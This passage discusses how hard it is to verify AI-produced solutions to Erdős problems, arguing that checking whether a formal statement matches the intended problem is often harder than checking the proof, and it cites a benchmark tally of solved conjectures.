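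Feng and colleagues found that the "lengthiest and most arduous step" of their project was checking whether the answers were already in the literature and whether they addressed the intended problem. This took more effort than deciding which proofs were correct. They don't separate the time spent on the two questions, so we can't tell how much of the work concerned intent. Still, the claim that statements are far easier to check than proofs looks doubtful for obscure Erdős problems. It is even more doubtful in Lean, because the kernel checks the proof and leaves people the hard part, which is checking that the statement matches the intended problem.

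The claim holds best for well-known conjectures about elementary objects, where decades of papers have settled the wording, and worst for questions that Erdős asked once or twice in passing. Many of the problems that AI systems solved in 2025 and early 2026 were of the second kind, but that has begun to change. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the benchmark's 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI.
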